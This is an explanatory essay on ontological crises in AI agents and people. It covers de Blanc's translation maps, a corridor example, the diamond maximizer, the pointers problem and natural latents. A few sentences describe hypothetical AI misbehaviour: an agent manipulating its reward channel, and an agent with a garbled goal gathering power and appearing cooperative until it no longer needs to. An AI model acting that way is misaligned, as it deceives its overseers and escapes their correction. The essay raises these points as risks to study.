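# Do agents hold one ontology or many, and do ontological crises arise?

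## What an ontology is, and what an ontological crisis would be

In debates about how agents form and keep their goals, an ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that an agent uses to model the world. An agent is any person, animal or machine that acts to achieve a goal. A farmer who thinks about fields, weather and debts has an ontology that includes those kinds, and a chess program may have one of pieces, squares and moves. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its goals are not well defined. De Blanc (2011) set out the problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, and writers on AI safety and on human values have since argued about how general it is.

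Some researchers think an agent has one ontology at a time, so a deep enough discovery leaves its goals undefined until the agent translates them into its new ontology. Others think that people, and perhaps AI systems, use many ontologies and switch among them as needed. On that view, a new theory is added to the existing ones and seldom disrupts anything. The disagreement is hard to follow without fixed definitions, because "ontology", "crisis" and "a distribution over ontologies" each have several meanings, and a claim can be true under one meaning but false under another.

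### Ontology, world model and utility function

An agent that values diamonds might start out as a gem collector. Its ontology contains stones, properties such as hardness and clarity, and relations such as lying in a drawer. It uses its world model to predict what will happen, for example that the three diamonds in the drawer will still be there tomorrow, or that a hammer blow would split one of them. The collector states this model in terms of its ontology, but two collectors with the same ontology can disagree about where the diamonds are. If one of them finds the drawer empty, it revises its world model and keeps its ontology. Most learning is of this sort. The ontology changes only when the agent begins to model the world in terms of other kinds of thing. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" interchangeably, but distinguishing them lets us ask how much of what an agent learns could affect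 its goals at all.

A utility function assigns each possible state of the world a number for how good it is by the agent's goals. The collector's might be the number of diamonds in existence. This is an idealisation, since hardly anyone could write down their own utility function, and people's choices may not fit one. But it shows that goals depend on an ontology, which is easy to miss when goals are described more loosely. Assigning numbers to states requires a list of possible states, and the ontology supplies that list. The list includes "three diamonds in the drawer" if the ontology has diamonds and drawers, but not if it has only particles with positions and velocities.

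Now the collector studies chemistry and learns that matter consists of atoms. A diamond is a lattice in which each carbon atom forms covalent bonds (bonds of shared electrons) with four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification*, an article on how to give an AI system a goal about the outside world, measures the amount of diamond by counting such atoms. Later the collector studies physics and learns that atoms are not basic either. Each has a nucleus of protons and neutrons, and quantum fields underlie those. The stones themselves have not changed, but the categories the collector can use to describe them have changed twice, and its goal is still stated in the original ones.

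An agent's context is the task, setting and recent events that affect how it thinks at a given moment. A diamond collector is in different contexts at an auction and at a chemistry lecture, even though nothing about diamonds has changed.

### How philosophers and computer scientists use the word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* describes the philosophical field of ontology, to a first approximation, as the study of what there is. It divides the larger discipline into four parts. Three of them cover what a set of beliefs commits a person to, what there is, and what the most general features of those things are and how they relate. The fourth, meta-ontology, covers what such questions mean and how anyone could answer them. While a philosopher who asks whether numbers exist is asking about the world, an agent's ontology is a fact about the agent. A collector who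 sorts stones into lucky and unlucky ones has luck in his ontology, even if no stone is lucky.

The study of ontological commitment comes closest to the sense of "ontology" used in the debate about crises. A method associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine is to write out a person's beliefs in a formal notation that makes every "there is" explicit, then ask what would have to exist for all the sentences to be true. A collector who believes "There are three diamonds in the drawer" is committed to the existence of diamonds and a drawer. But these commitments follow from what a person believes, whereas an ontology in the sense used here consists of the kinds a person thinks in. A chemist may hold that a diamond is nothing more than its atoms and still choose an engagement ring by thinking about stones.

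In computer science, an ontology is something people design. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, defines it as a set of representational primitives for modelling a domain, typically classes, attributes and relationships, together with constraints on their consistent use. Engineers write such vocabularies so that, for instance, independently developed databases can exchange data. A jewellers' association might publish one with a class for stones, an attribute for weight, and a rule that no stone has two weights. Gruber adds that a program which communicates in the vocabulary need not use it to encode its knowledge internally. The debate about ontological crises concerns this internal encoding rather than the shared vocabulary, which the association could change without disrupting any member's goals.

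We therefore have to infer an agent's ontology from how the agent thinks or behaves, rather than look it up in a published document. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* goes further and finds no compelling case for expecting ontologies to emerge in artificial minds.

### Three situations that share the name "crisis"

Suppose the collector replaces its old ontology with the chemist's instead of just adding chemistry to what it knows. The utility function counts diamonds, but the new world model lists atoms, positions and bonds. The old rule returns no number for a state of this new kind, much as a spreadsheet formula returns an error when someone has deleted the column it refers to. The goal is then undefined, so the agent cannot rank its options. This mismatch between a rule and a set of states is an ontological crisis in the strict sense, the one de Blanc described. The obvious repair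 is a translation map, a function from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. The map gives the number of diamonds that each arrangement of atoms amounts to, and the old rule can then be applied.

A different problem arises when more than one map is available, because each map can give the agent a usable goal and those goals can recommend different actions. Before the agent knew about neutrons, it had no reason to distinguish one carbon atom from another. Now it knows that carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same chemical bonds, and it is unclear whether a lattice of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Suppose the agent must choose between two plans. One produces 100 tonnes of diamond from carbon-12. The other produces 90 tonnes from carbon-12 and 20 tonnes, in separate stones, from carbon-14. The second plan produces more diamond if any nucleus with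 six protons counts as carbon (110 tonnes to 100), but less if only carbon-12 counts (90 tonnes to 100).

Learning more physics will not settle which nuclei count as carbon, since the agent already knows everything relevant about them. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that any nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom, however many neutrons it has. *Ontology identification* leaves the question open and compares it with whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who used to value whole human minds learns that minds have parts, finds some of those parts in chimpanzees, and has to decide how much they matter. On this argument, choosing a map between ontologies is itself a value judgement.

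In mathematics, a rule is not well defined if it gives no value, or several values, for some input. That may be why writers treat an undefined goal and a conflict between maps as the same problem. But an agent with an undefined goal needs some reasonable map, while an agent with conflicting maps has to choose one. A conflict is also easier to overlook. An undefined goal stops all planning at once. But the two readings of "carbon" agree on practically every diamond ever mined, because natural diamonds contain almost no carbon-14, so a collector could go a lifetime without discovering that its goal was ambiguous.

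People also use "crisis" for the distress or loss of motivation someone may feel when their picture of the world changes. *Ontology identification* describes a person who hears that reality is only atoms and the void, and wonders where love or free will could fit in. It argues that human desires evolved to respond to the brain's native representations of things such as other people. A description in terms of atoms does not trigger those desires, so the listener concludes that nothing of value is there. If the argument is right, the distress is a symptom of something like an undefined goal. However, this is an argument from analogy, and either condition can occur without the other. For example, a program whose utility function returns an error is not upset, while a person may be miserable on learning that the universe will end even though the meaning of her goals has not changed.

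The standard human example of an ontological crisis is a believer who loses faith in God, but her goals may all still be well defined. Her ontology loses God and keeps people and ordinary objects as they were, so her wish that her children be healthy is as well defined as ever. The goal under threat is doing what God wills, and even this need not be undefined. Even as a believer, she could describe a world without God, and she may have had a settled view of it, for instance that nothing in it would matter. A utility function that gives every godless state the same number is well defined but useless, because it ranks no action above any other.

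She may also face a limited version of the conflict between maps. She could do what God would have willed had he existed, or she could pursue the ends she thought his commandments served, and these differ on whether to keep the Sabbath. The example most plainly shows distress and loss of motivation. It comes close to showing an undefined goal only for a believer who derived every goal from God's will, and it is weak evidence that human goals in general become undefined when a theory changes.

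### Three meanings of "a distribution over ontologies"

Someone who rejects the idea that a mind has a single ontology may say that it has a distribution over ontologies. This phrase covers three different arrangements, and a table is enough to tell them apart.

The physicist Arthur Eddington opened his Gifford Lectures in Edinburgh by saying that he had drawn up his chairs to two tables. MacTutor's *Arthur Eddington's 1927 Gifford Lectures* reprints the passage. The familiar table is coloured, fairly permanent and, most importantly, substantial. The scientific table is mostly empty space, with electric charges rushing about in it whose combined bulk is less than a million-millionth of the table's. Eddington finds the two equally good for writing on, but he gives the scientific table the advantage if the house catches fire. It dissolves quite naturally into scientific smoke, whereas the familiar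 table undergoes a change that he can only regard as miraculous. Someone snowed in with an empty woodshed might see the table in a third way, as fuel.

Suppose such a person has a distribution of 0.6 on furniture, 0.3 on fuel and 0.1 on particles, and is deciding whether to burn the table. Burning it scores −10 if the table is seen as furniture, +6 if it is seen as fuel, and 0 if it is seen as particles, because one arrangement of particles is as good as another. Leaving the table alone scores 0 in all three cases.

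The numbers might represent *uncertainty over ontologies*, meaning that she thinks one of the three is right but does not know which. The expected score of burning is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = −4.2, so she leaves the table alone. She would also give up some of her score to find out more. If she learned that the fuel ontology was right, she would burn the table and gain 6. There is a 0.3 chance of that, so the information could raise her expected score by up to 1.8.

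It would be somewhat absurd to be uncertain whether a table is furniture or fuel, because it can be both. Uncertainty requires descriptions that compete. In Eddington's lecture, either a sheet of paper rests on continuous substance or a swarm of particles holds it up by striking it from below, and evidence can decide between the two. De Blanc's agents may have this sort of uncertainty, since he expects that in practice an agent would assign probabilities to many ontologies. Its programmers would state the goal in one ontology and have it translated automatically into the rest, so the agent would still depend on translation for every ontology except the first.

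The numbers might instead be weights on a *repertoire of ontologies*, all three of which she keeps using. Which one guides her thought depends on the context, and each weight is the probability that she uses that ontology in this context. Of ten people with her weights in her situation, about six would see furniture and leave it, about three would see fuel and burn it, and one would have no preference. None would arrive at −4.2. The weights can also change without any discovery about tables. For example, the weight on fuel falls nearly to nothing once the snow melts.

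*Ontology identification* expects any realistic agent to use different ontologies for different tasks, thinking about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclear physics when doing nuclear engineering. Meaningness' *Reasonable ontology*, an essay on everyday reasoning, argues that even the use of the most fundamental theory available depends on context. The quantum ontology describes the world independently of anyone's purposes, but it is useful only for unusual purposes such as designing nanoscale devices. Switching between ontologies can also cause confusion. *In praise of fake frameworks* suggests that people who wonder how a road can be real if time is not have switched ontologies without noticing. Their confusion is about what exists, and it need not disturb their goals.

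Finally, the numbers might give the proportions of a *blend*, in which several ontologies contribute to one judgement. She sees the table as both an heirloom and two hours of heat, and weighs one against the other. The arithmetic and the result, −4.2, are the same as under uncertainty. But she has no doubt about what the table is, so she would pay nothing for a test of which ontology is right. She could change her mind if she came to weigh the two considerations differently.

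Confusing a blend with uncertainty has practical consequences. If an AI system finds several things in its world model that might be what its programmers meant by "diamond", it could assign each a probability and maximise the average. *Ontology identification* recommends that the system ask the programmers instead, especially when the candidates would require different strategies.

### The two questions

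Holding many ontologies is a real alternative to holding one only if the agent has a repertoire or a blend of them. An agent that is merely uncertain assumes that one ontology is right, and it will have to translate its goals into that ontology once the evidence shows which it is. An agent with a repertoire can learn chemistry, use it in the laboratory, and keep wanting diamonds in the old sense everywhere else, without a translation map between the two ontologies.

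Ontological crises seem rare. Chemistry and physics have changed the accepted account of what a diamond is several times, for example, yet collectors have kept collecting diamonds. An agent having many ontologies would explain this, but so would translation maps that are so easy to find that nobody notices using them. Crises might also be more common than they seem, since distress is the only one of the three conditions that an onlooker readily sees.

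## The view that an agent has one ontology and must translate its goals when it changes

The case for a single ontology starts from how an agent chooses between actions. An agent that maximises expected utility lists the states an action might lead to, multiplies the probability of each state by its utility, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s runs over the possible states, P comes from the world model and U is the utility function. Because s appears in both factors, the agent's predictions and goals must use the same list of states. Suppose the diamond collector is deciding whether to store three stones beside a furnace. Using its new knowledge of chemistry, it predicts a 2% chance of a fire that would turn the carbon in the stones into carbon dioxide. Its utility function assigns 3 to a state with three diamonds and 0 to a state with none. But the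 function has no entry for carbon dioxide, so the agent has no utility to multiply by the 2%.

The collector cannot avoid this by keeping its goals in the old ontology and making its predictions in the new one. In the old ontology, diamonds are hard, clear stones, and nothing the collector has seen suggests that they burn. It knows about that risk only from the chemistry in its new ontology. To act on that knowledge, it needs a rule that a cloud of carbon dioxide contains no diamonds, and that rule is part of a translation map. Anyone who thinks an agent can hold several ontologies therefore has to explain how a discovery made in one can affect a goal stated in another.

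A goal about the agent's own sensor readings would not need translating, since the readings stay the same whatever the agent believes causes them. De Blanc notes that AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has a goal of this kind because it maximises the numbers arriving on a reward channel. He rejects the approach because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. For example, a collector that valued the sight of diamonds could hang a photograph of them in front of its camera.

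### De Blanc's translation map

De Blanc's motivating example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. When it adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell how good a state is.

Call the old set of states O1 and the new set O2 (de Blanc numbers them 0 and 1). The agent has a utility function U on O1 and needs a new one, U', on O2. If φ is a translation map from O2 to O1, the agent can value each new state x at whatever its old counterpart was worth:

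U'(x) = U(φ(x))

The map runs from new states to old ones because the agent now thinks in new states, but its utilities are defined on the old ones. De Blanc allows φ to be probabilistic, so it can map a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. U'(x) is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

It is hard to choose φ. De Blanc considers only ontologies with finitely many states, which the agent does not observe directly. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent keeps the same sensors and motors, which link the two ontologies. He wants the map to depend on how the states behave, not on their names. If the two models have nearly the same structure, the map should be close to one-to-one.

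To find such a map, he adds a second one, ψ, from old states to new ones, and tests the pair by round trips. (He writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, though it need not be a true inverse.) Start in a new state, translate it into the old ontology with φ, use the old model to predict what some action will do, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. A round trip that starts from an old state should work equally well, and each state should produce the same sensor readings as its translation. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises the total mismatch:

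Σ D(T2 ‖ ψ T1 φ) + D(A2 ‖ A1 φ) + Σ D(T1 ‖ φ T2 ψ) + D(A1 ‖ A2 ψ)

T1 and T2 are the tables of state changes in the old and new models, A1 and A2 are the tables of sensor readings, and the sums run over the available actions. (The published formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which gives the tables the wrong sizes to multiply. The version here follows the comparison de Blanc describes in his text.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the true model is certain of an outcome and the approximation gives it probability q, the divergence is −log₂ q bits. That is 0 bits when q is 1, 1 bit when q is one half, and infinite when q is 0.

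### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five squares.

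His program started from random maps and improved them by small changes until no change helped. This can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result:

| New square | Old square it maps to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still walk to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc grants that it might conceivably stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought, but his criterion rules that out. A map that sent new square 4 to old square 4 would imply that the agent sees the right end from there, whereas under the new model it is certain to see neither end. The approximation therefore gives probability 0 to what actually happens, which makes the mismatch infinite.

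The map describes movement along the corridor much less accurately. In the new ontology, a step right from the middle square always leads to square 4. The map puts the agent on old square 2 with probability 0.503 and otherwise on old square 3, so a step right takes it to old square 3 or old square 4. The reverse map sends old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, and sends old square 4 to new square 5. The round trip therefore gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, a divergence of about 1.5 bits, and gives the right end nearly 0.5. No map could be perfect here, because the old ontology has four squares and the new one has five. The goal still translates well because it concerns an end square, which the agent can recognise by sight. A goal about the middle of the corridor would have translated less precisely.

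### Objections to the method

An agent may not need to construct φ. It changes its ontology because of evidence, and the evidence often shows how the new states relate to the old ones. Special relativity, for example, capped velocities at the speed of light and gave a rule for combining them, (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). For two trains approaching each other, each moving at 50 metres per second, this differs from plain addition by about three parts in a hundred trillion. With this rule, someone who wanted the trains to pass at a certain speed would not have to search for a translation of that goal.

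The corridor example partly supports this. The agent could have found the fifth square by walking from one end to the other and taking four steps instead of three. It would then know which new squares are the ends, which is all its goal requires, but not whether the middle square corresponds to old square 2 or old square 3. Some agents also have no such history. If engineers train a new model from scratch and it predicts better than the old one, the training may not show how the two models are related, and somebody would then have to build the map.

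U(φ(x)) can also be well defined but fail to match what the agent wants. For example, an agent on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, might get more utility the further along it goes, so that U(x) = x. It then learns that there are really a hundred positions, and φ translates each new position by dropping its last digit. Positions 70 to 79 now all have a utility of 7, so an agent at 70 gains nothing from its next nine steps and a full unit from the tenth. If each step carries any penalty and the agent plans only a few steps ahead, it will stop at 70, although multiples of ten had no special value under its original goal.

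De Blanc's map has less of this problem because it is probabilistic. If the four old squares in the corridor have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones get 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. There are no flat stretches, but the first and last steps are each worth 1 and the middle two about 0.5, whereas even steps would each be worth 0.75. The criterion doesn't depend on U, so there is no particular reason for the values to come out smooth.

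A possible repair is to rank utility functions by how plausible they are as goals, favouring those that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. The agent would then adopt the most plausible one that agrees on average with the old utilities. On the line with a hundred positions, U'(y) = y/10 − 0.45 agrees in this way, since it averages exactly 7 over positions 70 to 79. But smoothness is not always right. The agent in the original corridor wants to be at the right end and nowhere else, and a smoother function would assign some utility to stopping short. Somebody has to decide which sort of function the agent should favour, and that is a value judgement much like deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

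In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one early commenter called the search for an algorithm premature because choosing an ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. The order is useful here because, with the real model first, a map gets an infinite penalty for treating something that really happens as impossible, but only a finite one for allowing things that never happen. The objection that the search is premature is harder to answer. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and accepts that it is too slow for large ontologies, and his corridor example is much simpler than a change from classical to quantum physics.

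### When translation goes wrong

Suppose an agent's goal is to maximise pleasure over time, and it learns from relativity that different clocks measure different times. Someone travelling at 90% of the speed of light ages 2.3 times more slowly than people on Earth. If the agent translates "time" as time on Earth's clocks, forty years of happiness on the traveller's clock count as 92, so the agent has a reason to launch happy people into space. If it translates "time" as time on each person's own clock, and it is planning for the next forty years on Earth, the traveller gets only 17 years of happiness, so the agent has a reason to forbid such travel. Both translations are reasonable, even though the goal seemed clear before the agent learned about relativity.

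A badly scrambled goal is not necessarily more dangerous than a slightly scrambled one. In the most extreme case, the agent can no longer make sense of the world and so can do little harm. Such confusion is unlikely, because the agent's own observations and reasoning led it to the new ontology. The agent may instead understand the world well but end up with a utility function that depends on things it cannot control, such as the exact positions of molecules in a gas. It would then have no reason to prefer one action to another, and might do nothing.

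The danger is much greater if the agent can act on its new goal. An agent with an alien but achievable goal would still have reasons to gather power and to appear cooperative until it no longer needed to, though people might at least notice such a bizarre goal. A goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added would be harder to notice, so this may be the worst case. An agent whose goal gained only a little noise would still be dangerous if the goal was complicated, as human values are, but some of the precautions its designers built into the goal might survive.

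Even cases that look harmless may be dangerous. An agent that almost certainly cannot affect its utility could devote itself to the remote possibility that it can, and collect resources to find out. When an agent's overall goal becomes undefined, its parts may also keep running. A component that manages memory, for instance, might go on acquiring memory with no higher-level process to stop it. De Blanc's claim that an agent must resolve a crisis before it can plan applies to planning for its overall goal, but a complicated system may do other planning too.

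This ranking assumes that designers write a goal explicitly in a particular ontology. If a system instead learns its goal from examples, it must apply that goal to unfamiliar situations from the start. A change of ontology may then be another unfamiliar situation, and a system that has coped with earlier ones would have a good chance of coping with it.

### The diamond maximizer

De Blanc's agent begins with an ontology that its programmers understand. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an AI system whose ontology its programmers may not understand. The system must turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It has unlimited computing power and no rivals, and its goal seems easy to define, which helps to isolate the difficulties that come from ontology. One difficulty is the "unknown substrate". Nobody can be sure what the universe is ultimately made of, so nobody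 can safely define the goal in terms of its basic ingredients. *Ontology identification* describes another difficulty, which is that programmers who look inside the system's world model see mostly ones and zeros, with no obvious way to tell which represent carbon atoms.

AIXI is an extreme case of this second difficulty. It considers every computer program that might be producing its sensor readings. A program that predicts a camera feed perfectly could represent the world in any format. People can interpret its predictions of the feed because they know what the camera records, but they have no general method for working out from the program how many diamonds there are.

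The programmers could instead restrict the system to a single ontology that they do understand. Suppose they are working in 1900 and allow only hypotheses in which the universe consists of indivisible atoms, each with a type and a list of bonds. They can then state the goal simply, as a count of the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Then the system observes quantum phenomena. It cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the system's camera. The system will therefore try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. That universe does not exist, and it is hard to say what the system would actually do.

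This system never has an ontological crisis. Its goal stays well defined and its predictions may be excellent, but its goal no longer concerns anything in the real world. That is a strong argument for building agents that can change their ontology, even though they will then have to translate their goals.

The programmers wanted the system to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends a similar principle, that discoveries about what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. Someone who values subjective experience should still value it after learning that people are made of parts. But this is a principle about how agents ought to respond, and the programmers still need a procedure that makes their system follow it.

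The programmers could limit the system to world models written in a language with recognisable objects and categories, then search each model for something that fits a description of diamond, such as units that bond to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral pattern. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed. But silicon crystals fit that description too, so the programmers would have to add details, such as the number of protons, and each detail makes the description depend more on the ontology they started with.

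Alternatively, the system could define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This definition would also need refining, because cameras and jewellers' advertising budgets cause such pictures too. The system could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but it would have to know what a programmer was. If it defined programmers in terms of carbon atoms, it would face the same problem again.

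There may be no single solution. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that researchers have treated problems of differing difficulty as one. Some concern granularity, as in de Blanc's corridor, where the agent learns only that a familiar space has more divisions than it thought. Going from atoms to quantum fields is harder, because the new ontology does more than divide the old objects into smaller pieces.

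### The pointers problem

Unlike the goals of the agents discussed so far, people's goals are not written down, which is a difficulty for any AI system meant to help them get what they want. John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. It arises even if nobody changes ontology, because a person and an AI system may have different ontologies from the start.

Wentworth models people as expected-utility maximisers whose world models are networks of variables linked by cause and effect. They observe few of these variables directly. Their eyes register light, from which they infer trees, cars and other people's moods. These inferred quantities are latent variables, and most of what people value depends on them. For instance, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily. Merely believing this would not be enough, though they will probably never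 find out whether it is true. People can even value the happiness of others they have never thought about. They can choose between actions by considering only what each would change, without working out how good the whole world is.

This makes it risky for an AI system to learn her values by asking her. Suppose it shows her pictures of possible worlds and has her rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. She ranks other worlds low because she notices news photographs of mass graves in them. The system may conclude that she wants massacres kept out of the news. She cares about how good the world actually is, but the system has learned what affects her estimate of how good it is.

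The system can't always just find out the true values of her latent variables, because its own model may not contain them. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy. The happiness of ghosts is an input to her utility function, but the system's more accurate model contains no ghosts. Adopting her model would make the system's predictions worse, while keeping its own would leave her utility function without an input. To help her, the system needs to know which things in the world, if any, her latent variables refer to.

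Wentworth's problem is close to de Blanc's, since in both a utility function belongs to one model and has to be carried over to a better one. De Blanc uses tables of states and considers a single agent that changes its ontology, while Wentworth uses a causal network and considers two agents that have different models at the same time. Neither gives much weight to the fact that people are always learning. A person's world model resembles a set of hypotheses that she is still choosing among, and her goals have to make sense under all of them.

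That suggests a way to prevent crises. The agent could state its goal in a loose ontology that leaves most of how the world works unspecified. It would then consider a more detailed hypothesis only if the hypothesis came with a map φ that interpreted its states in the loose ontology and was consistent with how those states change. The utility of a detailed state would be U(φ(x)), as in de Blanc's formula, but the agent would always have a map. A diamond collector built like this could consider any theory of matter that specified which of its states contained diamonds. However, the loose ontology could never change. If it were too rigid, the agent could end up like the system that took quantum physics for a simulation. If it were loose enough to accommodate any discovery, the goal stated in it might no longer mean anything definite.

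### When a translation map is guaranteed to exist

Some concepts, such as temperature, may be easier to translate between ontologies than others, such as ghosts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about when a latent variable in one model must be recoverable from another. For example, when a container of gas has settled to an even temperature, that temperature at least approximately meets two conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives you no further information about the other (*mediation*), and you can work out the temperature from either chunk alone (*redundancy*). They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

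Suppose a new theory makes the same predictions about the two chunks, and its own latent variables fully explain how the chunks are related. The theorem implies that these new variables determine the temperature. Each chunk reveals the temperature on its own, so the temperature is information the chunks share, and the new variables account for all such information.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. A new theory could use the complete state of either chunk as its latent variable. If the old variable could not be recovered from one of the chunks alone, a theory that used that chunk's state would not determine it.

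Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem still applies when the errors are small. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first. A person who sees only the second batch can infer that side almost perfectly, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The theorem implies that a person who knows only the coin's bias can also infer it, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

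A function from the new theory's variables to the old theory's is the kind of translation map de Blanc wanted, and it runs in the same direction. In his motivating example, if quantum physics reproduces the classical predictions about two parts of the region and explains how they are related, the agent can in principle recover the temperature it was supposed to maintain. But the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and the agent would still have to find it. It also doesn't guarantee a map for a variable like a ghost's mood, which nobody can read off from separate parts of a haunted house. The theorem doesn't settle how much of what people value resembles temperature in this respect.

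### What the view predicts

If an agent has only one ontology, it must translate its goals whenever that ontology changes. Ontological crises should therefore be common in any agent that learns deeply. For example, an AI system that makes diamonds would probably find a more efficient way to represent them long before it discovered anything new about matter, and it would then have to adapt its utility function to the new representation. De Blanc thinks people face ontological crises too, and he suggests studying how they reinterpret their values as a guide to building agents that share those values.

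The prediction is weaker if goals and discoveries concern different levels of description. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, suggests that everything people value exists only in high-level models, the ones that contain tables and chairs. If so, values can survive radical changes in what people believe about atoms and quarks. A footnote leaves open what would happen if the high-level model changed radically. This defence also abandons the assumption of a single ontology, because an agent with a high-level model and a low-level one already uses two. *Embedded Agency* acknowledges that such models do not match perfectly and may contradict each other, and that standard probability theory does not explain very well how to reason with both.

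A commenter on the forum post *which values are stable under ontology* claims that real values are fully robust to changes of ontology. The commenter's example is that people who learned they were collections of atoms redefined what they valued in the new terms and went on valuing one another. If translation is always this easy, an agent with one ontology would behave just like one that had never needed to translate.

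The view is easier to test where no translation map is obvious or where several maps conflict, because an agent with one ontology should have trouble translating its goals there. It might hesitate, or start to behave differently after learning something that seemed irrelevant to its goals. If each person has one ontology, this should happen to at least some people who study physics or chemistry.

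## The view that old ontologies are kept alongside new ones

A physics student who learns that tables are mostly empty space still puts her cup down on one. She may have kept the ontology she grew up with and added the physicist's as a second. In that case her everyday goals still refer to tables and cups, and she doesn't need to translate them. If she had only one ontology, she would first have had to translate those goals into the physicist's terms, however quickly.

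People who explain the student's behaviour this way disagree about whether her values belong to her old ontology, to feelings that do not depend on any ontology, or to each of the many ontologies she uses. Sceptics doubt that minds have definite ontologies. If they are right, the student had no definite ontology for physics to replace.

### Old goals and new rules

A hypothetical robot collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, people and pets, and its utility function counts coins. When a prankster swaps the world model for a model of particles, the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

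On one account, people resemble the robot before the prank. Their everyday world models contain themselves, other people and inanimate matter as basic elements. Pain in such a model is something like a label on a person, although physics has no such labels. A person can be selfish by treating the object labelled "me" differently from the rest. An AI system that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

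According to this account, people who learn physics keep their ontology and their utility function, and add rules that use the new physics in a limited range of situations. The diamond collector could deal with the furnace in this way. It needs only the rule that a diamond disappears in a hot enough fire, which comes from chemistry but mentions only diamonds and fires, both of which are in the old ontology. It can then calculate that storing the three stones beside the furnace has an expected utility of 0.98 × 3 = 2.94, against 3 for storing them somewhere safe, without deciding what a cloud of carbon dioxide is worth.

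So a discovery in chemistry can affect a goal about stones without a full translation map. A full map would have to cover even arrangements of atoms that nobody will ever come across, but the collector needs rules only for the few outcomes that matter to its plans.

Whether someone who lives like this has one ontology or two depends on how much they have learned. A person who knows nothing about carbon except that fire destroys diamonds has one ontology and an extra fact. A chemist has two, because she can think about things in the second that have no counterpart in the first, such as which atoms in a stone are carbon-14. This matters in unfamiliar situations. The layperson has no rule about dropping a diamond into molten iron, but the chemist can work one out because she knows that molten iron dissolves carbon. Both people's goals still belong only to the old ontology.

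The rules give no answer when a discovery makes possible something that the old ontology excludes. People ordinarily assume that a person can't be copied, divided or merged, and many of their values depend on this assumption. If minds could be copied, a candidate in a town of 1,000 voters could make 1,001 copies of herself and win every election, provided each copy had a vote. If all the copies shared one vote, two of them who had lived apart for thirty years could fairly complain that they were different people. The town could not work out from facts about particles what an equal say now meant. This account explains how people have avoided translating their goals so far, but it gives no reason to expect that they will always be able to avoid it.

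There is an argument that they have nothing to translate even then. A person's brain is a physical system that turns the state of the world into a picture of tables and people, and then judges that picture. If m forms the picture from the physical state x, and U judges it, then U(m(x)) is already a rule for valuing physical states. Learning physics lets the person see this rule in more detail. She may dislike it and want to change it, but her goal was never undefined. However, m has to produce a picture of every possible state, and nobody knows what picture a brain would form of a world of merged minds. The rule would also include the brain's mistakes, so it would value a good enough fake diamond as a real one.

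Engineers could build an AI system on the same plan, letting it form any world models but assign utilities only in its original ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), an essay on how AI systems may come to represent the world, discusses whether designers could "lock" an agent's ontology, and suggests that doing so might seriously limit what the agent can learn. Locking only the ontology of its goals would limit its learning less. But the more of its planning the system did in new terms, the more rules it would need for converting its predictions back into the original ontology. Eventually those rules would amount to the full map that the design was supposed to avoid.

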